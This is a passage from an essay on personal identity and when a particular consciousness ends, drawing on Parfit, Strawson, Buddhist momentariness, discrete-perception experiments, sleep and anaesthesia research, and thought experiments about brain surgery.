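Unger's answer seems to have changed. By 2000 Unger held that a sentient being exists for exactly as long as its mind does, and that even "a quite rudimentary mind" is enough for such a being to exist. On this later view, Ruth survives if her mind is the same mind in a reduced state.

Supporters of psychological continuity can also disagree about Ruth. Olson and Witt discuss people with severe dementia, who can no longer think about themselves but keep some memories, preferences and tastes. Almost any version of the account implies that these people have survived. Ruth has kept less, perhaps only a dislike of cold from before the infection.

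Parfit once proposed a threshold of at least half as many direct psychological connections from one day to the next as hold for nearly every actual person. Suppose nearly everyone has at least 10,000 (an invented number). If Ruth has 100, she falls short of the required 5,000 and, by this standard, has ceased to exist. A dementia patient who starts with 10,000 and loses a tenth of the remaining connections each month would drop below the threshold in the seventh month, although very little would change that day.

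McMahan gives two reasons to reject verdicts like this. One concerns someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease who learns that, after losing nearly all his memories and beliefs, he will suffer terrible injuries without an anaesthetic. It seems rational for him to be afraid. This is Williams's argument in a realistic setting, and it has the same weakness, since fear may be a poor guide to identity.

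McMahan's other reason, which doesn't depend on fear, is that somebody still feels pain after the decline. If that is not the original patient, a new subject must have come into existence in the same brain just as the old one vanished.

Olson and Witt use this point against the common view that a person, meaning an intelligent and self-conscious being, could not exist without being a person. On that view, Ruth stopped existing when she lost these abilities, and the being now in her bed was never a person. But the infection only took abilities away, so it would be strange if it had created a new conscious being. If the being in the bed already existed before the infection, it had Ruth's healthy brain and education then, and it is hard to explain why it couldn't think as she did.

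Defenders of the threshold could reply that existence comes in degrees, so that Ruth has partly ceased to exist and nobody has suddenly replaced her. McMahan thinks this idea may be as plausible as his own, although it means giving up the assumption that a thing either exists or doesn't. If existence doesn't come in degrees, the embodied mind account is more believable in Ruth's case, since her capacity to feel never stopped and the same tissue supports it.

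Global workspace theorists might question whether Ruth feels pain. If the infection has destroyed even the memory that holds information for a few seconds, there may be very little left for a workspace to broadcast to. Her grimaces could then come from specialised processes that never produce a conscious feeling. To decide whether she is in pain, they would need to know whether the signal from an injury reaches anything besides the systems that make her flinch.

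## Views on which experience comes in separate moments

The philosophers discussed so far disagree about what keeps a subject in existence, but most assume that something does. Others think that subjects last only for a moment, or that there are no subjects, just experiences. If they are right, people mistake a series of connected experiences for one lasting subject.

### Hume's bundle

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume reported that whenever he looked for his self, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, light, love or pain. He concluded that a person is "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions", which follow one another extremely fast. He thought that people believe in a lasting self because these perceptions resemble and cause one another, so the mind moves from one to the next without noticing that they are distinct. He compared the soul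 to a republic, which stays the same republic while its citizens and even its laws change.

Looking inward and finding no self doesn't show that there isn't one, since the thing that looks might never be among the things it finds. Hume raised a worse problem himself in an appendix a year later, admitting that he couldn't explain what unites the perceptions in a bundle. Resemblance and causation also hold between different people's perceptions. If Peter's anger makes him shout and the shout frightens Paul, a perception in one bundle has helped cause a perception in another. Without some narrower relation, Hume can't say where one consciousness stops and the next begins, so he can't say when one has ended.

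### Momentary events in Buddhist philosophy

*Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) traces the idea that perception is a series of separate moments to the Abhidharma school of Buddhism in the third century BCE, long before Hume. Buddhist philosophers were still developing the doctrine of momentariness in the fourth century CE, according to *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism*. In this doctrine, a person is a stream of mental and physical events, and nothing owns them. Each event arises because of earlier ones and ends almost at once.

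Vasubandhu, who wrote in the fourth or fifth century, gave a surprising argument for this:

1. Everything that arises also perishes.
2. Perishing has no cause, because an absence is not something that a cause can produce.
3. So a thing does not have to wait for anything to happen before it perishes. If it survived its first moment, nothing later could make it perish, and it would last for ever.
4. So it perishes as soon as it has arisen.

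A hammer seems to destroy a pot, which counts against step 2. Vasubandhu answered that the hammer only changes what comes next, so moments of broken pottery follow moments of pot. Step 3 looks weaker today. A radioactive atom can last for years and then decay without a trigger, so an uncaused ending need not be immediate.

These views explain continuity by causal links between moments, where other theories appeal to identity. *The Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, gives the example of a lamp that burns all night. The flame at dawn is neither simply the same as the flame at dusk nor unconnected with it, because each stage of the burning caused the next. Vasubandhu similarly argued that people remember their own experiences and not a neighbour's because a memory arises in the same causal series as the original experience. Like modern defenders of psychological continuity,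 he has to say which causal links count.

### Strawson's short-lived subjects

Galen Strawson, a contemporary British philosopher, agrees that nothing mental lasts long but thinks that subjects are real. According to a review of his book *Selves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a self need not have persistence, agency or personality, or be distinct from the whole human being. It only has to be a subject of experience that is a single mental thing. Strawson thinks that lasting systems in the brain, where a materialist might look for such a subject, are not unified enough to count as single things. He prefers "thin" subjects, which exist only while an experience is going on. He calls this the Pearl View because it implies that a human life contains many selves in a row, like pearls on a string.

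Strawson says his own experience comes in separate moments. He has described consciousness as constantly restarting, as if he kept coming back from brief but complete unconsciousness. He accepts that the human being called Galen Strawson will exist next year, but he writes of his inner self, "I do not think of me as being something in the future" (quoted in Sloww's notes on *Things That Bother Me*).

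Temperament may partly explain this. In the same passage, Strawson says he has a very poor personal memory and little interest in his past. Someone like that could feel unconnected to the person he was last year and still be the same subject he was ten seconds ago. The reports of restarting bear more directly on the question, but William James also looked inward and found no breaks of this kind.

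The London Review of Books' *The I in Me* notes that Strawson allows a self to last for a short time, because experience always takes up some interval. But he doesn't think this unity extends very far. Dainton's overlap model would let it extend across a whole waking day, since each short experience shares a part with the next. Xu's *The Necklace View of the Self* tries to combine Strawson's short-lived selves, or "pearls", with Dainton's continuous consciousness. But if neighbouring experiences overlap all day, there is no obvious place for one pearl to end. Strawson's view requires real breaks in the stream of consciousness, and whether there are any is partly an experimental question.

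He also needs to explain why so many people feel that they last. In *So It Goes*, the philosopher David Velleman traces the belief to memory, as Percy and Gómez-Emilsson do, and also to the structure of experience. Velleman adds that if the enduring self is an illusion, the idea of it need not be coherent. These may be the source of the belief, but people would have such memories whether or not a self endured, so tracing the belief to them doesn't show that it is false.

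### Parfit on what matters in survival

Derek Parfit reached a related position, though he made no claim about how long an experience lasts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he defended reductionism, the view that a person's continued existence consists only of a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He compared persons to a club that stops meeting, after which some of its members start a club with the same name and rules years later. If the original rules don't cover this, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even for someone who knows about every meeting. Parfit thought questions about whether a person has survived can be empty in the same way.

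He also argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future is connected with you through memories, intentions and character, not whether that person is you. Much of his case rests on imagining that a person divides in two, but a simpler difference between these connections and identity is that the connections come in degrees.

Mark Johnston objected that even if identity consists in such connections, it doesn't follow that people should care about the connections instead. Someone can love a friend, who is made entirely of particles, without caring about the particles. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reductionism alone makes identity unimportant, but it doesn't answer the argument from division.

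### What removal would end

On Strawson's view, surgery under deep anaesthesia does not end any subject, however much the surgeon removes, because the last thin subject ended when the anaesthetic took effect.

Removing a critical part can still make a difference if experience comes in separate moments. A lamp's flame is replaced from moment to moment, but blowing it out is still different from letting it burn. Similarly, a Buddhist philosopher can say that destroying someone's cortex stops a series of experiences that would otherwise have continued, even though there was no lasting thing to end. The claim that removing critical parts ends a particular consciousness then applies to the series rather than to a subject, and a part is critical if the series can't continue without it.

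For Parfit, "ends" can describe how many connections are lost. Suppose a woman at 70 has only a fifth as many direct connections with her 30-year-old self as she had with herself from one day to the next. She lost them gradually, so strong connections still link each day to the one after. If a brain injury at 30 did the same damage overnight, she would wake up with just as few connections to the woman who went to sleep, and the chain would break because Parfit counts connections as strong only if at least half remain. Whether the injury is worse than 40 years of ageing in this respect depends on whether direct connections or unbroken chains matter more, and Parfit thought both mattered.

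This scale measures the survival of a person better than that of a consciousness. As in Ruth's case, someone could still feel pain after the injury, no matter how few memories survived. A reductionist could also count the continued working of the brain areas that produce feeling as a connection, but would then have to decide how much weight to give it.

### Later events that change earlier perceptions

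Some neuroscientists think experiments support the view that experience comes in separate moments. In an illusion called colour phi, two discs of different colours flash one after the other in different places. People see a single disc that moves across and changes colour halfway. They can't have seen the change before the second disc appeared, because they didn't yet know what colour it would be. In a similar illusion of touch, people who receive quick taps at the wrist and then near the elbow feel the taps hopping along the arm from one place to the other.

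In 2009, Frank Scharnowski and colleagues tested how long such effects can last. They used verniers, vertical lines whose lower half sits slightly left or right of the upper half. They showed two verniers with opposite offsets in the same place, one after the other, for 30 milliseconds each, and people saw a single line with a blend of the two offsets. The researchers then applied a magnetic pulse to the back of the head. According to a 2022 letter to *Inference* by Peter White, a psychologist at Cardiff University, the second offset dominated if the pulse came between 45 and 120 milliseconds after the first line appeared, and the first dominated if it came between 145 and 370 milliseconds. The brain was evidently still combining the lines long after both had gone.

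Herzog and colleagues explain these effects with a two-stage model. The brain first analyses a scene unconsciously and in fine detail, for up to 400 milliseconds. Once it settles on an interpretation, the whole result becomes conscious at once. This includes a kind of label for duration, so a person can experience a flash as lasting 50 milliseconds without the experience itself lasting that long.

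### Offsets that merge and offsets that don't

In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) tested this model with longer displays. A vertical line appeared, followed by 18 pairs of lines, each pair further from the centre than the last. Each line lasted 20 milliseconds, and the whole display lasted 750 milliseconds. Observers saw two streams of lines moving apart and attended to one.

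If only the first line had an offset, observers saw the offset all along the stream. If a later line had the opposite offset, the two could cancel out. The researchers adjusted the offsets so that each observer could identify a single offset about 75% of the time. When two opposite offsets merged, answers matched each one about half the time.

| When the offsets appeared (each opposite to the one before) | Result |
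|---|---|
| 0 and 290 ms | They merged for all ten observers, even when observers tried to report only the first |
| 0 and 450 ms | They merged, but about half of the observers could report the first when they tried |
| 0 and 570 ms | They did not merge, and observers reported the later one |
| 0, 330 and 490 ms | The first two merged, but observers could report the third |
| 330 and 490 ms | Observers could report each one |

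The most important display had three offsets. The second merged with the first, which was 330 milliseconds away, rather than with the third, which was only 160 milliseconds away. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues infer that the brain collects features in separate time windows, and that a boundary fell between the second and third offsets. In another experiment, three offsets in the first 450 milliseconds merged with one another, as did three later ones, but the two groups did not merge.

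*Is Consciousness a "Stream"?* describes a test of discrete perception. If perception comes in frames, people should experience two events separated by the same interval sometimes as simultaneous and sometimes as successive, depending on whether a frame boundary falls between them.

Most of the analyses included only eight to ten observers, but the effects were large. In the experiment with three offsets, the researchers left out two of the 11 observers because the offsets at 0 and 330 milliseconds had not merged for them, and the test required that merging.

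In later work, the windows look less like frames of a film. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, flashed a ring during the display, and the offsets still merged. A gap in the stream is known to stop offsets on either side of it from merging, presumably because the brain treats the two parts as separate objects. But with 12 observers, a gap did not start a new window, so offsets can fall within one window without merging. Vogelsang, Menétrey and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration*, also note that observers group the lines differently, and that which offsets merge varies with the grouping.

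Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, looked for the two stages in the brainwaves of 18 people. Participants gave the direction of a single offset correctly 70% of the time, but did no better than chance with two opposite offsets. A computer program could still identify from their brainwaves whether the second offset had come early or late. It relied mainly on a pattern at the back of the head that began about 200 milliseconds after an offset. A later pattern, further forward, differed between correct and incorrect answers, starting about 460 milliseconds or more after the display began.

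So the brain kept track of details that the participants could not report. Menétrey and colleagues acknowledge that the later pattern might reflect deciding on an answer rather than seeing the line, and that neither pattern shows exactly when participants became conscious of it.

### Disputes about perceptual frames

White's main objection is that the brain combines information over different periods for different tasks. People can put together the letters of a word if they all appear within 80 milliseconds, three corners of a square within 240 milliseconds, and the dots that form a letter within as much as 500 milliseconds. In Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues' experiment, the period over which observers combined information ranged from 290 to 450 milliseconds. White concludes that many processes finish at different times and that their results reach consciousness piecemeal.

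White's evidence counts strongly against a single frame rate, but Herzog and colleagues never proposed one. They think a percept occurs whenever processing settles, which may take longer for a harder task. The evidence is more of a problem for the idea that everything a person experiences changes at the same time.

Rufin VanRullen, who reviewed the group's later work in *Inference*, favours frames of about a tenth of a second, partly because perception varies with brain rhythms. *The Rhythmic Embodied Perception Framework of breath, brain, and perception* describes an experiment in which people's detection of very faint stimuli depended on the phase of a seven-cycle-per-second brain rhythm shortly before each stimulus appeared. White replies that such rhythms explain only 10 to 20% of the variation in what people perceive, and that perception could vary slightly with a rhythm and still be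 continuous.

*In the interest of saving time* (Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues) argues that continuous perception with a delay could produce the same illusions. The brain could use a sliding window, always combining the last few hundred milliseconds of input. *Building perception block by block* (Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog, 2019) answers that as the window slid over the two discs, it would contain first one disc, then both, then only the other. People should therefore see a still disc, then movement, then another still disc, but they see only the movement. This rules out a simple sliding window, but not a continuous process that holds back or corrects its interpretation of the first disc.

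Fekete and colleagues also doubt that an unchanging brain state could be an experience of movement. They argue that if someone experiences the disc in ten successive positions within 350 milliseconds, the brain has to change state about 29 times a second. Using recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, they estimated that the cortex could switch cleanly between states twice a second but not 20 times a second.

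Doerig and colleagues reply that one state can represent a whole movement, just as a motion detector gives a single output for it. In their view, the experience of motion only seems to extend in time. They describe this as close to illusionism, which denies that experiences have the special felt qualities they appear to have. Their reply won't satisfy someone who thinks that seeming to experience movement is the same as experiencing it. The monkey recordings can't settle that disagreement, because they are relevant only if each felt change needs its own change in the brain.

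### From separate percepts to separate subjects

*The Neurobiological Basis of the Conundrum of Self-continuity* (2022) argues from discrete perception to a discrete self, and describes consciousness as a chain of moments separated by gaps. The experiments don't support all of this.

The merging of offsets shows that people can't report them separately afterwards, but people might still have experienced the first offset briefly, before the brain revised the experience and left no memory of it. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that nothing could distinguish this from a delay in becoming conscious. But a brief experience may leave traces. In a related illusion, in which one shape makes an earlier one invisible, Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin found that people were much better at telling whether the earlier shape had been there if they answered very quickly. Herzog's group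 could say that the quick answers came from unconscious processing, so this evidence isn't decisive either.

Even if each percept becomes conscious all at once, experience need not have gaps. Herzog and colleagues leave open whether a percept vanishes immediately or stays until the next one replaces it, like the time on a digital watch. If percepts stay and the senses update separately, a percept from one sense can continue while another sense updates. For example, if vision updated every 370 milliseconds and hearing every 250, starting together, they would next update together after 9.25 seconds. Until then, whenever one sense updated, the percept from the other would continue.

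How experience feels can't settle whether it has gaps. People would notice a gap only if something in their experience registered it, and an interval without experience contains nothing that could. Herzog and colleagues compare this to a line of ink, which looks continuous although it consists of atoms. *An Unavoidable Mind-Set Reversal* gives examples of physical breaks that people experience as continuous, such as the tunnel effect, in which an object passes behind a screen and seems to keep moving behind it. A feeling of flow could also come from separate moments that each represent what has just passed. Strawson's feeling that his consciousness restarts doesn't show that there are gaps either, because it could come from shifts of attention during an unbroken stream.

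Snapshot theorists use the waterfall illusion to illustrate how a still moment might feel like movement. After people stare at a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards without getting any higher, so an experience of motion may not need an experience of changing position. *Physical time within human time*, a 2023 commentary, notes that this use of the illusion has drawn sustained criticism. People watch the rocks for several seconds, so the illusion doesn't show that an experience with no duration could seem to contain movement.

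Separate experiences could also belong to a single subject. A computer screen that redraws its picture 60 times a second is still one screen. McMahan could accept that experience comes in bursts and say that one subject has them all, because the same brain keeps its capacity to produce them. Dainton and Bayne would lose the unbroken stream they rely on, though they could appeal instead to a lasting power to produce experience. Only someone who already thinks, as Strawson does, that a subject is nothing more than its current experience could conclude that a new subject appears after each gap, every few hundred milliseconds.

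## Whether dreamless sleep or anaesthesia ends a consciousness

If a particular consciousness is an unbroken stream of experience, it ends the first time the stream stops. Most people believe their stream stops every night in dreamless sleep. Anyone who holds this view of consciousness must either show that experience continues during dreamless sleep or accept that no consciousness survives it.

Two schools of Indian philosophy disagreed centuries ago about whether consciousness continues in dreamless sleep. According to Windt's *Just in Time*, followers of Advaita Vedānta identified the self with pure consciousness. They reasoned that the self would disappear if consciousness lapsed, so consciousness must continue without any thoughts or images. The Nyāya school held that a self is conscious at some times and not at others, so it can continue to exist without consciousness during dreamless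 sleep.

Advaita and Nyāya philosophers argued over what people know when they wake and say that they slept peacefully. The Advaitins thought that these people remember a conscious state, while the Nyāya philosophers thought that they wake refreshed, remember nothing, and infer that they slept peacefully. Evan Thompson, to whom Windt is responding, objects that the inference is circular. People could infer from the inactivity of their minds and senses that they knew nothing during the night, but their only evidence of that inactivity is that they knew nothing.

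Brain recordings now provide other evidence of inactivity, but this evidence also depends on reports, because researchers can learn which recordings go with a lack of experience only by asking people.

### Waking sleepers to ask what they experienced

Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues studied seven people over 44 nights in a laboratory (*Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, 2013). A sound woke them every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever stage of sleep they were in, and they described the last thing they had experienced, if anything. They could also say that they had been experiencing something but had forgotten what.

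*Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* gives average figures for what people report when woken from sleep. They report no experience after 58% of awakenings from N2, a middle stage of sleep, and after 77% of awakenings from N3, the deepest stage, also called slow-wave sleep. They report dreams after 82% of awakenings from REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements. So sleepers sometimes experience something even in the deepest sleep.

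Thompson stresses that people who wake remembering nothing may have had experiences and forgotten them. Windt adds that dream researchers already trust what people say immediately after waking, so they should also take seriously reports of experience without a dream. She suggests that such experience might contain only a sense of the present and of time passing. It might occur in some people with insomnia, who feel that they lay awake although recordings show they were asleep. Thompson still allows that some sleep is completely unconscious, so on his view consciousness has gaps, though fewer than people suppose.

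If a brain signal always accompanied dreaming, its absence would be evidence of a gap in consciousness even if the sleeper's memory were poor. *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness* describes a promising candidate from a later study that woke people repeatedly. Before people reported dreams, slow brainwaves were weaker and fast ones stronger towards the back of the brain, whether or not the dreamers remembered any content. But *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* reports that attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. One study that used the same method, with blinded analysts, found no difference.

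### What fails in slow-wave sleep

Cortical neurons remain active in slow-wave sleep, so it isn't obvious why experience should stop. Tononi and Boly argue that it stops because the neurons fall silent for tens to hundreds of milliseconds after a burst of activity, almost regardless of what triggered the burst. Most inputs therefore have the same effect, so the neurons can no longer influence one another in very specific ways.

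Researchers electrically stimulated the cortex of people with epilepsy. When the patients were awake, the stimulation set off a chain of responses whose timing was tied to it. In slow-wave sleep, it set off one large slow wave, during which the neurons stopped firing. Activity then resumed, but its timing was no longer tied to the stimulation, which suggests that the chain of cause and effect had broken even though no neurons had been lost.

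The perturbational complexity index, the rough stand-in for integrated information, turns this difference into a number. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calculate it in four steps:

1. They send magnetic pulses through the skull and average the brain's electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds.
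2. They estimate the activity at many points on the cortex. For each point and moment, they write 1 if the pulse had a statistically significant effect and 0 if it did not, which produces a large grid of digits.
3. They compress the grid, much as a computer compresses a file. The algorithm reads through the digits and starts a new piece whenever it has completed a sequence that it has not met before. The string 0101010101010101 takes only three pieces, while 0110100011101001, which has just as many ones, takes six.
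4. They adjust the number of pieces for the size of the grid and its proportion of ones, so that a grid of random digits would score about 1.

The index is low if the response stays near the coil. It is also low if the response spreads widely but every area responds in much the same way, because the grid is then repetitive and easy to compress. One volunteer scored 0.51 when awake. During non-REM sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief local response and a score of 0.21. A stronger pulse produced a response across much of the cortex, but the score rose only to 0.23.

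| State | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Partly sedated with propofol, a common anaesthetic | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol or xenon, or deep sedation with midazolam | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state, with inconsistent but purposeful behaviour | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome, in which patients are aware but can barely move | 0.51 to 0.62 |

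Researchers then looked for the brain complexity score that best separated conscious from unconscious conditions. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) reports results from 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious, including some who had been dreaming. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the two kinds of condition without error.

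The researchers chose the cutoff to fit those 150 people, so its performance in other patients is a better test. It correctly classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) applied the same cutoff in Moscow and found that 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it.

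Some vegetative patients also scored above the cutoff, 9 of 43 in the first study and 4 of 11 in the second. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it. Sinitsyn and colleagues had follow-up information on three of the four patients in the second study. Within six months, one had become minimally conscious and the other two had not improved.

### Dreams under anaesthesia

People can dream under general anaesthesia, although it looks like a cleaner break than sleep. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants. Typically 3% to 8% of patients in large clinical trials recalled a dream, compared with often 40% to 80% of participants in experiments. Experimenters usually question people as soon as they wake, and patients questioned sooner remember more, so some surgical patients probably dream and forget. Lighter sedation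 in the experiments may also explain part of the difference.

In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* (2025), Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues sedated 20 volunteers so deeply with propofol that waking them took a loud call and a hard squeeze of the shoulder muscle. They woke the volunteers 52 times and got 29 answers they could interpret, 24 of which suggested that the volunteer had been experiencing something.

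A low score on the complexity index doesn't establish that someone is experiencing nothing. Bajwa and colleagues used a variant of the index with a different scale. Scores fell from about 54 in waking volunteers to 22 under sedation, in line with earlier work, but they were no lower before reports of no experience than before reports of dreams. This comparison is weak because there were only five reports of no experience and the measurement ended a minute before each awakening.

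### Surgery under deep cooling

A clearer gap occurs in some operations on the aorta, the main artery from the heart. Surgeons may have to stop the patient's circulation, so they first cool the body to protect the brain. *Quantitative Electroencephalography Monitoring in Type A Aortic Dissection Surgery* describes how the brain's electrical activity decreases during cooling until the electrodes detect none. Once the circulation restarts and the patient warms up, the activity gradually becomes continuous again.

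The recordings stop showing activity at an average of 17.5°C, according to *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system*, but this varies between patients. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that 75% to 88% of patients still have some activity at 20°C, and that in one study patients had to be cooled to 12.7°C before more than 95% had none. Surgeons can safely stop the circulation for an estimated 20 to 30 minutes at temperatures between about 14°C and 20°C. Some patients don't recover fully, and *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* links a slow return of continuous activity to neurological problems after surgery. Some studies also link these problems to a long period without activity.

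Scalp electrodes can miss faint activity deep in the brain, so a silent recording doesn't prove that every neuron has stopped. But forgotten dreams are a much less plausible explanation here than in sleep. Under integrated information theory, a silent cortex can be conscious if its neurons are ready to fire, but even then a cortex whose neurons are too cold to respond would presumably not be. When such a patient wakes up and recognises their family, the subject has apparently survived a period with no stream of consciousness.

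### Surviving through a capacity for consciousness

Dainton holds that the subject lasts because its capacity for consciousness does. Duncan agrees, and says that a person has this capacity if the relevant parts are arranged so that the person is conscious or would be with "appropriate stimulation".

That phrase needs a limit, because someone might be able to make a desk conscious by rearranging its atoms, and nobody would say that the desk had a capacity for consciousness all along. Duncan therefore rules out any intervention that adds or removes the parts directly responsible for consciousness, or that rearranges them more than stimulation inevitably does. Alarm clocks, splashes of cold water and cardiopulmonary resuscitation count as stimulation, but a transplant of the frontal lobes does not if those lobes are among the parts responsible.

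A person in slow-wave sleep passes this test despite a low complexity index, because the index measures how the cortex responds now, while Duncan asks what would happen if someone woke the sleeper. The cooled patient probably passes too, because warm blood restores the conditions the brain tissue needs to work but doesn't rebuild the tissue.

This account fits what nearly everyone believes about sleep and surgery. Its critics argue that keeping the capacity is neither sufficient nor necessary for survival.

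### Whether keeping the capacity is enough

Suppose a surgeon anaesthetises you and takes ten seconds to replace the neurons that generate your consciousness with perfect copies, one at a time. On Dainton's and Duncan's accounts, the person who wakes up two hours later is you, because each small replacement preserves the capacity for consciousness. If the surgeon instead destroys all the neurons at once and installs the copies ten seconds later, both accounts imply that you no longer exist.

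But nobody experiences anything during either procedure, and the same copies end up in the same skull. The main difference is that the first procedure briefly connects the new neurons to some of the old ones, and it is hard to believe that this decides whether you live.

People are likely to react differently if you are awake during the gradual procedure, eating a piece of chocolate that you taste without interruption. You then seem to survive as whoever continues to taste it. McMahan holds that you survive only if the replacement is much slower than this. His view gives the more natural answer if you are under anaesthetic, that you do not survive, but it also implies that the person eating the chocolate is replaced by somebody else while the taste continues. Being awake should not decide who survives, just as it should not in the version of Williams's torture case with an anaesthetic.

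Defenders can reply that survival is obvious in the chocolate case, so people should accept it in the anaesthetised case too. But Unger, drawing on similar cases, thinks that continuing experience distracts people and that they judge better when they imagine a procedure without it. Defenders therefore need an independent reason to trust people's reaction to the chocolate case. Duncan's argument from thinking would provide one, but only for those who already accept that a single experience can last through a change.

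### Whether survival requires the capacity

The opposite problem arises when the capacity lapses and then returns. Some comas probably involve damage to the parts that generate consciousness, so that for a time no stimulation could wake the patient. If those parts heal, Duncan's account implies that the person who wakes up is someone new. Duncan accepts this for Aurora, an imaginary patient whose injured brain repairs itself. He recognises that many people will find it wrong, and suggests they could amend his account so that shared parts or causal links make the patient the same person before and after the lapse.

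Dainton and Bayne instead broaden the idea of a capacity, so that a subject also survives if its brain would regain the capacity by itself under normal conditions. Dainton has considered a still broader version, in which a "defective" capacity also counts if fairly minor alterations could restore it, no matter who makes them.

These proposals give different verdicts on four versions of a tonsil operation that goes wrong. In each, you are under anaesthetic throughout, the surgeon accidentally or deliberately disables the parts that generate your consciousness, and someone wakes up on time with every particle back where it was. The last column gives the verdict of a simpler rule, that the subject is the same if the same matter produces consciousness again.

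| What happens to those parts | Intact capacity (Duncan) | Capacity the brain can restore by itself | Defective capacity | Same matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug slightly rearranges them, and your brain reverses the change | You end | You survive | You survive | You survive |
| The same drug, but the surgeon has to give an antidote | You end | You end | You survive | You survive |
| A laser wrecks them, and a machine puts every atom back | You end | You end | You end | You survive |
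| The surgeon dissolves them in acid, and the machine rebuilds them from the same particles | You end | You end | You end | You survive |

The first two rows are a serious problem for Duncan and for Dainton and Bayne. It would be strange if a tiny, temporary change killed the patient, and stranger still if the patient's life depended on whether the same chemical came from the brain or a syringe. Saying that the capacity is defective avoids both results, but it makes the boundary vague. Damage can get steadily worse with no obvious point at which repair stops being minor, and Dainton admits there would be many borderline cases.

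Loosening the requirement also makes it less believable that the capacity is enough for survival. Suppose aliens destroy your body and most of your brain, and keep only a damaged remnant of the tissue that generates consciousness. They repair this remnant with neurons from a famous politician and install it in the politician's head. The person who wakes up remembers winning elections. If a defective capacity is enough, this person might be you, although hardly anything of you is left and the remnant was at one point unable to produce any experience.

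The bottom two rows are less decisive. Some people feel they would survive even the tank of acid, but others will think the machine has made a new subject out of old material. If the machine had used different atoms of the same kinds, many more people would call the result a copy. Those who think the original atoms save the patient are giving great importance to matter that a healthy brain constantly replaces.

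### Gustafsson's stream without a gap

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposed in 2011 that ordinary unconsciousness does not break the stream of consciousness. He thinks the last experience before dreamless sleep and the first one after it can be co-conscious, as two successive notes are. The sleeper would experience one as leading into the other, as if no time had passed between them. James described only how such connections seem to the person who has them, but Gustafsson's proposal requires them to be real.

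Gustafsson's proposal is hard to refute. Someone who wakes feeling that experience has started afresh may have forgotten a dream, or may be too groggy to notice a faint trace of it. But he relies on very few introspective reports, and grogginess makes those unreliable too.

The proposal also seems to stretch the specious present from about a second to a whole night. Gustafsson could answer that only intervening experience matters, and that dreamless sleep contains none. Deep cooling makes this answer less convincing, because if all brain activity has stopped, only the brain's structure can preserve a trace of the last experience, and such a trace looks like an ordinary memory.

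Even if experiences connect across most nights, a subject would survive only if they connected every night. If a person's first experience on waking failed to connect with the last one of the evening before, a new subject would wake in the same brain, and nothing else would distinguish that morning from any other.

### Coming back into existence, or not

Someone can accept the gaps and say that subjects exist intermittently. A watch taken apart for repair is arguably not a watch, but the owner gets the same watch back. Perhaps a subject likewise stops existing in dreamless sleep, as Tononi and Boly write, and the same subject exists again in the morning.

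If the same matter makes the same subject, this view easily accounts for all four tonsil operations. But most of the matter that underlies a person's experience leaves the brain within a few months, so nobody would last a year. Allowing for slow replacement solves that problem, but aliens could collect the discarded matter over the years and build a second working brain from it. The second brain would have the original matter, while the first would have an unbroken history of gradual replacement, and the original subject can't be identical to both. An immaterial soul with no parts would avoid this difficulty, but few philosophers now believe in one.

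The remaining answer, which Strawson accepts, is that a new subject wakes up each time. No experiment could rule this out, because the new subject would have the same memories and feel as sure of having gone to bed the night before. But if this is right, nobody has a selfish reason to avoid the next morning's hangover, unless such reasons can extend to a different subject. Most philosophers think it much more certain that people survive sleep than that survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness, so they reject that requirement.

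### Switching a part off and taking it out

If a consciousness lasts as long as the capacity to be conscious, an anaesthetic suspends it without ending it, because the critical parts are still there when the drug wears off. But if those parts were destroyed, a surgeon would have to replace them to restore consciousness, and the new parts may give rise to a new subject.

Parts that could be put back fall in between. Suppose a surgeon removes a region the brain needs to produce experience, keeps it alive in a dish for an hour, and then reconnects it perfectly. The consciousness has ended by Duncan's test, because reconnecting the region adds parts and rearranges them. It has also ended on Dainton and Bayne's proposal, because the brain could never have recovered the region by itself. On the broader proposal, the answer depends on whether reconnecting a piece of brain is a fairly minor alteration.

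"Minor" can't mean whatever surgeons are able to do, because then the same injury would end a consciousness in one century and only suspend it in the next. Dainton avoids this by referring to the size of the alteration, but he gives no measure of size. People who believe in intermittent existence don't need one, because they can say that the subject returns when the region does. But if they say this, nothing about the patient during that hour determines whether the consciousness ended when the surgeon took the region out or was only interrupted. That depends on whether someone drops the dish before the region is put back.

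## Brain damage and which parts are critical

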